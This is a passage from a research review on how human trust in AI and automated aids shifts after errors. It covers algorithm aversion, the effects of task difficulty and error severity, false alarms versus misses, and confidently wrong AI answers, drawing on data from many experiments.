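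Counting also predicts that people's steps should differ between the groups with 70, 80 and 90% reliable aids, but they did not differ detectably. This is weak evidence against counting, because the predicted differences are small and the experiment was probably too small to detect them. Suppose everyone began by expecting 80% reliability, as firmly as if they had seen five answers, and then counted. Over the 40 trials, the average fall would be about 3.7 points with the 70% reliable aid and 4.3 with the 90% reliable one, and the average rise would be about 1.3 and 0.7 points respectively.

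Guo and Yang's results are more informative. When they fitted their model to people's ratings of simulated drones, errors generally had a larger weight than successes. The model already accounts for each user's expectations and the drones' record, so simply counting successes and errors would not produce this difference. The trust ratings in the picture experiment also suggest that people give errors extra weight. If the three groups' final ratings (about 57, 74 and 82) were probabilities, and trust had settled, people would have been giving each error 1.4 to 2 times the weight of a success. Both results depend on treating trust ratings as estimates of reliability, which they may not be.

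Reliance can also look lower after an error because the people who see more apparent errors already relied on the AI less. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of, and so seemed to have made an obvious mistake. They revised their own estimate in response to the next recommendation in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. But these apparent mistakes were concentrated among people who seldom revised their estimates anyway. With controls for the person, the round and the recommendation, the gap shrank from about 11 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant. People did still move slightly less far toward the next recommendation.

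### A measurement that would separate bias from inference

To tell a bias from a sound inference, researchers need to ask users how likely the aid is to be right, as well as how much they trust it. Biswas and colleagues did this with 240 people, who used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, respectively. Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be correct, and said what their estimate would be after a correct answer and after an incorrect one. They then completed ten trials, saw the true answer each time, and gave a new estimate.

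Suppose a participant thinks an AI has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and would raise that estimate to 73% after a success or lower it to 63% after an error. The fall of 7 points is 2.3 times the rise of 3, which is the ratio consistency requires at 70%. These estimates also show how firmly the participant holds the starting belief. It is as firm as if they had already seen nine answers and counted 6.3 as correct, because one more answer would make the count 7.3 or 6.3 out of 10. Another participant who also starts at 70% and would rise to 73%, but would fall to 55% after an error, gives errors more weight than their own expectations justify.

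Biswas and colleagues used such answers to calculate how far each person should have moved after every trial. People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far (0.52 of the calculated step). This doesn't show whether they were biased, because halving both the rise and the fall leaves their ratio unchanged, and the main analysis gives one figure for successes and errors together. A higher figure for errors than for successes would indicate bias, while equal figures would indicate cautious but even-handed inference. The grammar task would be an especially good test, because an unbiased user who puts the AI's accuracy below 50% should react more to a success than to an error, whereas one with a strong bias against errors would still react more to the error.

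Participants in the experiment that Guo and Yang drew on rated both the drones' reliability and their own trust in the drones after every trial, but Guo and Yang modeled only the trust ratings. The reliability ratings could also help show whether the larger fall is a bias. If perceived reliability changed as a count of successes and errors predicts while trust fell further, people would be judging the drones' record correctly, and the extra fall would have to come from something else, such as annoyance or the harm an error had done.

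## Errors by machines compared with the same errors by people

Many researchers think that when an algorithm and a human adviser make the same error, people lose more trust in the algorithm. An algorithm here is any rule that turns information into a forecast or recommendation, from a short formula to an AI.

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" both for the claim that people lose trust faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same error and for the claim that people dislike algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that an influential paper about what people do after seeing an algorithm err has been cited as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. Someone could prefer algorithms at first and still abandon them faster after an error. Testing the first claim therefore takes four measurements: trust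 in the algorithm and in the person, each with and without the error.

### Five forecasting experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results. Another group made its own 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

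People who had seen the model perform chose it much less often. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between people who had watched both forecasters and people who had never seen the model's results. Yet people's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the three studies that used this task. In two more studies, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The gap in how often people chose the model was smaller in those studies, at roughly 15 points in the larger one (1,036 people), but in the same direction.

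Of the people who watched both the model and the human forecaster, 83% saw the model do better. These people still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

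These choices show that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, but not that they lose more trust in it than in a person. Participants' ratings of their confidence in each forecaster, from 1 to 5, are better evidence for this comparison. The table combines the groups that had and had not seen each forecaster's results.

| Study | Model, results not seen | Model, results seen | Person, results not seen | Person, results seen |
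|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or oneself | 3.10 | 2.56 | 2.65 | 2.57 |
| Airlines, model or oneself | 3.49 | 3.32 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Airlines, larger repeat | 3.68 | 3.35 | 2.88 | 2.84 |
| Students, model or a stranger | 3.29 | 2.86 | 3.06 | 2.88 |

The study in the last row comes closest to testing the claim. In the other studies, the person compared with the machine was the participant, and people have reasons to bet on themselves that have little to do with trust. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 pictures. Of the students who learned that an automated aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose to have their reward depend on their own decisions. Some said it was fairer to earn a reward by their own work. People may also want some control over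 the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

In the study in the last row, 354 new participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study. Confidence in the model was 0.43 points lower among people who had seen its results, while confidence in the stranger was 0.18 points lower among people who had seen the stranger's. The stranger's errors were larger on average, which should have lowered confidence in the stranger more, so the result supports the claim. However, confidence in the model started higher, and the two ratings ended almost level.

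### Whether people expect machines to be perfect

*Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) reviews research comparing trust in people with trust in machines. When people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error, the usual explanation combines two beliefs. The first, which psychologists call the perfect automation schema, is that machines are nearly perfect, so any error is a sign of something badly wrong. The second is that a machine will repeat its mistakes, whereas a person can learn from them.

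People expect machines to make fewer errors than people, but they don't expect perfection. Dzindolet and colleagues told some students that an automated aid would help them with the soldier pictures, and others that they would see the previous participant's decisions. They told both groups that the help would be imperfect. On average, the students expected about 14 errors in 200 from the machine (93% correct) and 46 from the person (77% correct).

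In the larger airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. They had greatly overestimated both the model and themselves, so anyone who saw real results was bound to be disappointed.

Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose a human because they think a human has a better chance of being exactly right. Every group thought the model had the better chance. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, those who had seen it perform chose it less often (55%) than those who had not (63%).

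Many people also believe that humans learn from mistakes better than machines do. On a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the person is much better), participants rated learning from mistakes at 3.7 to 3.9. In this task, they overestimated how much people learn. The average error of the 206 participants in the second study fell only from 29.1 percentiles in their first 15 forecasts, for which they saw the true results, to 28.6 in the next ten.

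Losing more trust in a machine than in a person is reasonable if the machine does repeat its mistakes. But Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings only for exploration, and the ratings do not show that believing machines repeat their mistakes causes the larger loss of confidence.

### Financial advice over three rounds

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) compared human and AI advisers before and after an error. The participants were South Korean adults who had invested in funds. In the first experiment, 189 people read the same recommendation, attributed either to certified experts or to an AI adviser. They trusted the AI more (4.79 against 4.44 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to rely on it (4.63 against 4.12), so they showed no initial dislike of algorithms that an error could have reinforced.

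In the second experiment, 294 people received three rounds of advice. Everyone got good advice in the first round. In the second, about two-thirds learned that the recommended fund had lost money, while the rest got good advice again. About half of those who saw the loss then read an explanation of it before the third round, in which everyone rated the adviser again.

The single error lowered trust by about 0.95 points relative to continued good advice, but the drop did not last. Between the first and third rounds, average trust rose from 4.55 to 4.73 among people who received no explanation, from 4.50 to 4.75 among those who received one, and from 4.60 to 4.88 among those whose adviser made no error.

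Han and Ko conclude that trust in AI is especially sensitive to errors, but their results do not show that it is more sensitive than trust in a human adviser. The error's effect on trust, satisfaction and willingness to rely on the adviser over the three rounds did not differ significantly according to who had given the advice. With about 50 people in each of six groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The decisions were also hypothetical, and a fund can lose money even when the advice to buy it was sound, so some participants may have blamed the loss on bad luck.

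### A human teammate's mistake

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) found that trust fell more after a person's mistake than after a robot's. Forty people built figures from blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. The teammate was a person working with the experimenter for half of them and a humanoid robot for the other half. The instructions were correct in the first round but left out a block in the second, and the teammate then admitted the mistake. Participants rated their trust after each round.

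| Average rating | Human, before mistake | Human, after mistake | Robot, before mistake | Robot, after mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 6.19 | 4.39 |
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 3.36 | 4.54 |
| Willingness to rely | 6.10 | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.34 |
| Overall trust | 5.94 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.42 |

Overall trust fell by 1.31 points for the human teammate and 0.33 for the robot. Very little of this difference comes from judgments of ability, because competence ratings began almost level and fell by similar amounts (2.01 and 1.80).

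Almost half of the difference comes from benevolence, the belief that the teammate cares about one's well-being. The robot's benevolence rating rose by more than a point in the round when it made the mistake. Its admission of the mistake may explain the rise, since participants rated their trust only after hearing it. One participant wrote approvingly that the robot wanted to take the blame. Most of the rest of the difference comes from willingness to rely on the teammate, which started much higher for the human and ended at the same level for both.

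The study is therefore poor evidence that people punish human errors more, but it counts against the idea that they always punish a machine's errors more. It was also small, and practical matters such as travel time affected which teammate each participant worked with. The robot used a language model to answer questions, but its instructions and its mistake were scripted, so we can infer little from the result about how people respond to errors that language models make by themselves.

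### Why starting levels matter

People initially trusted the machine more in the study with the stranger, and the person more in the Delft study. In both studies, the one they trusted more at first lost more trust, and trust in the two ended at similar levels. This could happen even if people treated errors by machines and people the same way.

The students expected a machine to be right 93% of the time and a person 77%. If both were actually right 70% of the time, someone with those expectations who watched each for long enough would lower their estimate by 23 points for the machine and 7 for the person. The drop would be over three times as large for the machine only because they had expected more of it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw 15 forecasts, so their larger loss of confidence in the model could come partly or wholly from their higher expectations of it.

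Starting levels matter much less after a single error. If both expectations are as firm as if they came from ten earlier answers, one error lowers the estimate for the machine by 8.5 points, from 93% to 84.5%, and the estimate for the person by 7 points, from 77% to 70%. Han and Ko's experiment would probably not have detected a difference this small. But people may hold their expectations of an unfamiliar machine less firmly. If those expectations are only as firm as if they came from three earlier answers, the same error lowers the estimate for the machine by 23 points.

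The size of a loss of trust also depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. In the larger airline study, people who had seen only the model's results expected it to rank 15.2 states exactly right, compared with 30.4 among people who had seen no results. For people's own forecasts, the corresponding figures were 8.4 and 16.7. The drop was about 15 states for the model and 8 for people's own forecasts, but about half in both cases.

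Researchers could avoid much of this problem by giving a human and a machine the same record of successes, checking that people trust them equally and expect equally good results from them, and then introducing the same error. The Delft competence ratings come close to this design by accident and show no clear difference between the human and the robot.

Different starting levels of trust do not explain all of Dietvorst and colleagues' results. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the person still bet on the person, especially if they had seen the model perform. The researchers suggest that confidence ratings may not capture all of people's distaste for a model they have seen err, or may be less meaningful when people have never seen the model's results.

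## Which errors cost the most trust

Two errors by the same machine can reduce trust by very different amounts, so comparing a machine with a person is only fair if both make the same error. Four properties of an error could matter: how easy the task looks to the user, how much harm the error does, whether it is a false alarm (reporting something that was not there) or a miss (failing to report something that was), and how likely the user is to notice it.

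How easy a task looks, how noticeable an error is and how much harm it does often vary together, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a loss of trust. A translation app might turn "thank you" into "goodbye" in a language the user half knows. The task looks easy and the user spots the error at once, but it causes only a moment's embarrassment. The app might also turn "twice a day" into "every two hours" on a medicine label in a language the user can't read. This error is dangerous, but the user can't notice it. If trust falls further after the first error, the reason could be that the task looked easy, that the error was noticeable, or both.

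### Failure on an easy task

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred on only difficult trials or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

In both experiments, people whose aid had made errors on easy trials trusted it less than people whose aid had made errors only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where its help could have benefited them most. They became more willing to report a target, and their overall performance was worse.

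The usual explanation is that people take failure on an easy task as a sign of failure on harder ones. Someone who sees an aid miss a target in plain view will doubt that it can find a hidden one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, express this reasoning mathematically, using a model from the theory of school testing. In their model, each solver has a single level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

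Suppose a strong solver fails 2% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak solver fails 20% and 90%. A user who thinks a new solver is equally likely to be strong or weak sees it fail once. If the problem was easy, the probability that the solver is weak rises from 50% to 91% (20 / 22). If the problem was hard, it rises only to 60% (90 / 150).

This reasoning is sound for people, but it misleads when the problems that are hard for an AI differ from those that are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to adults and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

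Then 809 other participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem. They estimated it again after seeing ChatGPT's answer to a different problem and whether that answer was right. When that answer was wrong, their estimates fell further if the problem it answered was easy, but the effect was modest. The fall was 0.076 points smaller for each extra percentage point of adults who got the problem wrong, which implies a gap of about 5 points between the easy problems (9% of adults got them wrong) and the hard ones (77%). The same calculation gives a gap of about 11 points for participants who were predicting another person's answers. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment is about how people reason, which doesn't depend on the model.

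A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux used real errors by a chatbot that answers parents' questions. The 905 participants, all current or expecting parents, saw conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. One group saw misunderstandings that a sensible person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, whereas advice on brands of baby food is useless and bizarre. The answers shown to the two groups were matched in pairs that other parents had rated as equally useless.

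The stranger errors lowered trust 75% more than the less strange ones. At the end, 39% of the people who had seen the stranger errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot (roughly 6 and 15 people), so the evidence about later use is weak.

### Easy errors are also easier to notice

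An error on an easy task could also reduce trust more because more people notice it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites the target-detection experiments as evidence that people's use of an aid depends on how obvious its errors are, which is different from claiming that it depends on how easy the task is.

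Data from *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) help to separate the two. Participants read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of either a jacket or a laptop, each with a label naming the product, and said whether they agreed with the label. Ten sentences were easy to classify (one mentioned pockets and a hood), ten were difficult, and ten were impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". In three groups of 45 people, eight of the 30 labels were wrong (73% accuracy), and the groups differed only in whether the errors fell on easy, difficult or impossible sentences.

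Nobody told participants which labels were wrong. Afterwards they estimated, on average, that 66% of the labels had been right when the errors fell on easy sentences, 73% when they fell on difficult ones and 78% when they fell on impossible ones. The table converts these estimates into numbers of errors and compares them with the number of labels participants rejected during the task, some of which were correct.

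| Where the eight errors fell | Labels rejected, out of 30 | Errors estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Difficult sentences | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Impossible sentences | 4.2 | 6.6 |

People caught nearly all the errors on easy sentences. On average, they rejected only about four of the ten labels on difficult sentences and about three of the ten on impossible ones, though eight were wrong in each case. Some said they had agreed with the label when in doubt.

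The difference between the groups seems to come from how many errors people noticed, not from how harshly they judged each one. If easy errors had carried extra weight, people who saw them should have estimated more errors than they had objected to, but they estimated slightly fewer. The other two groups estimated more, perhaps because they remembered having been unsure. Papenmeier and colleagues had predicted that people would miss more of the errors on harder sentences. They did not say whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, and they asked about accuracy, not trust.

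Everyone in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment learned whether ChatGPT's answer was right, so differences in noticing errors can't explain the results. A problem's ease seems to itself affect what people expect of AI, but less than a comparison of noticed and unnoticed errors would suggest.

### A test with diagrams

The most direct test of whether errors on easy tasks reduce reliance did not find that they do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in project planning. For each diagram, they saw a sketch and the written instructions someone had given the tool, and earned 10 cents for correctly predicting whether the tool would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of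 the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the tool's results.

In the second part, participants could pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they wrote themselves, and would receive 50 cents for each success. They bid the most they would pay, and the computer drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool. The best strategy under this procedure is to bid what the chance is worth, since any other bid risks missing a good price or overpaying.

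More errors reduced the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25, p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had also expected ease to matter more after several errors, but it did not.

One other prediction was that easy errors would lower bids at least as much as hard errors would if there were two more of them, within a margin of 5 cents. It received partial support. The result was significant for three easy errors against five hard ones, but just missed significance for one against three. This is weak evidence because two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so bids could fall within the margin even if ease made no difference.

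Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by distinguishing whether an AI's pattern of successes and failures matches what users expect from how clearly users can see that pattern. People rely on calculators without hesitation, although calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and can do nothing else, because everyone knows what to expect of them. On this account, errors on easy tasks damage trust when they leave users unsure what the tool can do. In the experiment, the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, or in the reverse order, to make the pattern easier to see, and failures on the simplest diagrams were as easy to learn as failures on the most complex ones.

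The explanation is plausible, and it could reconcile this result with the mathematics experiment. People who have seen only one failure have to guess what else the AI can do, and the ease of the failed task is one of their few clues. They would need that clue less if they had seen ten attempts and a summary. But the experiment doesn't test the explanation, because the pattern was equally clear in all the groups. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which some patterns would be hard to detect.

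Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux suggests that people don't always learn when to rely on an AI, even when the pattern is clear. Over 60 decisions, 117 people assigned math problems to either a person or an AI and learned whether each choice had succeeded. Blue problems were easy for people (78% correct) and green ones were hard (23%). The AI got 66% of each color right, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers as a person might, only 55% of participants settled on this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a neutral black box. Despite the color coding, many participants seem to have expected an AI that was better than people at hard problems to be better at easy ones too.

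There are also more ordinary reasons why the bids might not have shown an effect:

- Bids were not very sensitive even to the number of errors. When the tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, the average bid fell by 6 cents, which is what a 12-point drop in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth.
- The margin of error leaves room for an effect of about 3 cents, as large as the effect of two additional errors.
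- A person could draw any of the diagrams, so "easy" and "hard" were closer together than in the mathematics experiment.
- Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams had reason to bid less on those and more on complex ones, and an average over all the diagrams would hide this.

Two further results suggest that how easy the errors were had some influence. People who had seen easy errors rated AI in general as less useful than they had at the start (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This second result came from an exploratory search through many comparisons. It remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that easy errors lower people's expectations of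 an AI, but mixed evidence that they make people use it less.

### Errors with worse consequences

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2017), in *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust*, compared trivial errors with severe ones. They recruited 200 people online and analyzed the answers of the 154 who had paid attention. Participants followed an illustrated story in which they lived with a household robot that carried out ten tasks. The robot made no errors in one group, while in the other four it made three errors, then did four tasks correctly, then made three more errors. One trivial error was bringing an orange when the user had asked for coffee. Severe errors included leaving a pet hamster outside in very cold weather and putting the user's phone in the toaster instead of charging it.

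The story ended with a fire in the kitchen. Participants could trust the robot to deal with the fire, not trust the robot, work with the robot as a team, or trust neither the robot nor themselves. Their choices were moderately associated with which errors they had seen (p = 0.001). People who had seen six severe errors refused to trust the robot more often than expected if errors made no difference, and chose teamwork less often. People who had seen six trivial errors refused no more often than expected, and most of them chose to work with the robot. The other two groups saw both trivial and severe errors, in different orders, so their results also involve timing.

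Every group that saw errors saw six of them, so the number of errors can't explain the difference. The difficulty of the tasks probably can't either, since almost anyone could tell an orange from a cup of coffee or a toaster from a charger. But the researchers classified the errors by asking people to rate their magnitude, and putting a phone in a toaster is stranger as well as more dangerous than a minor error, so strangeness may explain some of the difference. The final choice also concerned a dangerous situation. People who had seen a robot endanger a hamster had a specific reason to doubt it in a fire, but they might have lost less trust in its ability to make coffee.

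People may also act differently in real life than they say they would in a story. Rossi and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and others in which a robot guided people out of a building filled with artificial smoke. Everyone followed it, although it had behaved erratically beforehand. Some participants in that experiment, and in a similar one, did not believe they were in real danger, so the result is not conclusive. Rossi and colleagues also cite Muir and Moray, who argued from research on other machines that small errors that accumulate do more lasting damage than one large error. In a later paper, *A matter of consequences*, the same group still lists the effect of error severity among the open problems in research on trust in robots.

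### False alarms and misses

False alarms give people evidence about how reliable an aid's warnings are, while misses give them evidence about how reliable its silence is. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, the household learns to ignore it. If it stays silent during a real fire, they learn not to take its silence as a sign of safety.

False alarms and misses damage different behavior. Wickens and Colcombe explain that people who have had many false alarms respond to warnings slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. People who have experienced misses stop assuming that silence means all is well, so they keep checking for themselves and have less attention left for other work. A single trust rating could fall by the same amount in both cases and hide this difference, which may be why Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that misses and false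 alarms had similar effects.

Designers can usually trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence the aid needs before it warns. Wickens and Colcombe did this in two experiments with an aid that warned student pilots about other aircraft. To simulate the work of flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. The aid judged 60 of every 80 aircraft correctly in both experiments, but it made different errors in each.

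| Aid's setting | False alarms | Misses | Warnings that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 10 | 36 of 46 (78%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| Readier to warn | 16 | 4 | 42 of 58 (72%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |

Pilots complied less with warnings from the aid that warned more readily, but they did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted this improvement, reasoning that pilots who could rely on the aid's silence would not need to keep looking at the traffic. They conclude that misses did more harm than false alarms here and that designers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms. The comparison is between two separate experiments and concerns what the pilots did, not how much they said they trusted the aid.

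About half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course. Real hazards are usually much rarer, so a larger share of warnings will be false. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 case in 100, and an aid detects 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. About 85% of its warnings will be false, but when it gives no warning, a hazard will be present only about once in 940 cases. Someone who ignores the warnings but relies on the aid when it is silent may be responding reasonably to its record, but they will also ignore the few real warnings.

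Misses appeared to reduce trust more than false alarms did in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the pill-checking experiment with 50 pharmacists. Thirty pharmacists checked 100 filled medicine bottles with an AI's help and rated their trust after each one. The AI approved two bottles that contained the wrong drug (misses) and rejected 16 that were correctly filled (false alarms). Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of how certain the AI was.

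Across both groups, trust fell significantly further after a miss than after a false alarm. When Kim and colleagues analyzed the groups separately, the difference was clear among pharmacists who saw the chart but not significant among those who did not. They suggest that the chart made the misses look worse because it had shown the AI to be certain. If so, the difference had more to do with the AI's stated confidence than with the type of error. When the AI correctly rejected a wrongly filled bottle, trust rose among pharmacists without the chart. It fell among those with the chart, probably because most of the charts for these bottles showed the AI to be unsure.

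A miss may reduce trust more than a false alarm because its consequences are worse. It could send a patient home with the wrong drug, whereas a false alarm only means that someone has to look again. One pharmacist said of the false alarms that an AI "should be there as a cautionary tool". Surprise could also explain the difference. The AI's approvals were right 60 times out of 62 and its rejections only 22 times out of 38, so a pharmacist who kept track of both had much more reason to trust an approval than a rejection. There were also only two misses, and every pharmacist saw the bottles in the same order, so anything unusual about those two bottles, or about when they appeared, would look like an effect of misses in general.

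## Errors stated with high confidence

The pharmacists' reactions to misses suggest that an error may reduce trust more when the AI's answer was presented with high confidence than when it came with a warning that it might be wrong. Many AI systems indicate confidence, for example with a percentage, a label or a firm tone.

Confidence is miscalibrated when it does not match how often the system is right. If an app gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, its confidence is well calibrated. If it rains on only 40, the app is overconfident, and if it rains on 95, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of many answers, because even a calibrated system is wrong one time in ten when it states 90%. But users see answers one at a time, so researchers also call a single answer miscalibrated if it is confidently wrong or unconfidently right. A chatbot is confidently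 wrong if it gives a 95% chance that a museum is open on Mondays and the museum is closed. A plant app is unconfidently right if it gives only a 20% chance that some berries are edible and they are.

Wrong answers given with high confidence and right answers given with low confidence do harm even before they change anyone's trust. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right half the time. When the label fitted the answer (high for a right one, low for a wrong one), the advice raised the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points. When the label was misleading, the gain was only 2 points. People who started with a wrong answer usually corrected it if the AI gave the right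 answer with high confidence, but usually stayed wrong if the AI gave it with low confidence.

### Bets on a question-answering system

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how miscalibrated answers affect later trust. Participants saw 60 questions in a row, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the AI had been right and how much they had won or lost. The questions were about invented facts, such as a painting found in a hidden vault, so nobody could know the answers or look them up, and the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

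On ordinary trials, the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45 and 85% when it was right and between 20 and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about nine in ten correctly. (The researchers call these trials calibrated, but strictly the AI was underconfident, since every answer above 55% was right.)

A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary trials. A second group of 30 people saw ten ordinary trials, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70 and 100%, then 45 more ordinary trials. When the first confident error appeared, the second group bet 8 cents on average, and only 20% of them judged it correctly. Over the experiment, bets averaged 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the second group. Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared each person's bets before and after the errors and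 estimated a lasting fall of 1.4 cents.

People were betting on their own judgment, so the bets measure trust in the AI only indirectly. Someone who was sure that an answer was wrong had as much reason to bet 10 cents as someone who was sure it was right. A smaller bet therefore suggests that people trusted the confidence figure less as a guide, not that they expected the AI to be wrong more often.

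Some lasting caution was reasonable. Before the five errors, people had typically seen about three answers stated with at least 70% confidence, all of them right. Someone who judged the accuracy of such answers by counting how many had been right would have put it at about one in three just after the errors and about three in four by the end of the session, compared with 100% in the control group.

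A further 40 people saw five correct answers given with 10 to 40% confidence instead of the confident errors. Their bets fell much less, but were still significantly lower than the control group's. Dhuliawala and colleagues compare this with evidence that people are more forgiving of others who underrate themselves. A simpler explanation may be that people came to doubt only the range of confidence figures that had misled them. On ordinary trials, confidence was below 40% about 17% of the time and 70% or more about 26% of the time, so those who had seen the underconfident answers would then have had fewer later bets to reduce.

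However, correct answers stated with low confidence cost people almost as much money as errors stated with high confidence. After the 15th trial, people earned 4.2 cents per trial if they had seen the underconfident correct answers and 4.0 cents if they had seen the confident errors, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. Bet sizes alone therefore understate the harm of underconfidence.

### From one confident error to nine

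Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people in each group. The table gives the estimated fall in each person's bets, the average bet and the share of judgments that were correct.

| Confident errors | Estimated fall in bets (cents) | Average bet up to trial 40 (cents) | Correct judgments up to trial 40 | Average bet after trial 40 (cents) | Correct judgments after trial 40 |
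|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 92% | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 87% | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 84% | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 86% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 80% | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 72% | 5.8 | 84% |

The fall after a single confident error was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The estimated fall grows up to five errors and then shrinks slightly, but with such small groups the differences between five, seven and nine errors may be due to chance. Earnings kept falling as the number of confident errors rose. From the 19th trial on, people who had seen none earned a total of 207 cents, compared with 158 for those who had seen five and 118 for those who had seen nine.

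After trial 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%, but they still bet less, 5.3 cents per trial instead of 6.8. At that accuracy, each cent they bet earned them about 0.8 cents, so betting less cost them roughly 1.2 cents per trial.

The description of the fall as "lasting" needs some qualification, because the whole session averaged 6.7 minutes and the 45 trials after the errors would have taken about five. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the time between uses might weaken their distrust.

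In another version of the experiment, each question was labeled as trivia or mathematics. Confident errors occurred in only one type, trivia for 31 people and mathematics for another 31. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over. People did distinguish between the two types, betting an average of 5.0 cents on the affected one and 5.4 on the other. They might find this harder with a real system, where questions are not labeled and the types overlap.

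### Learning what confidence figures mean

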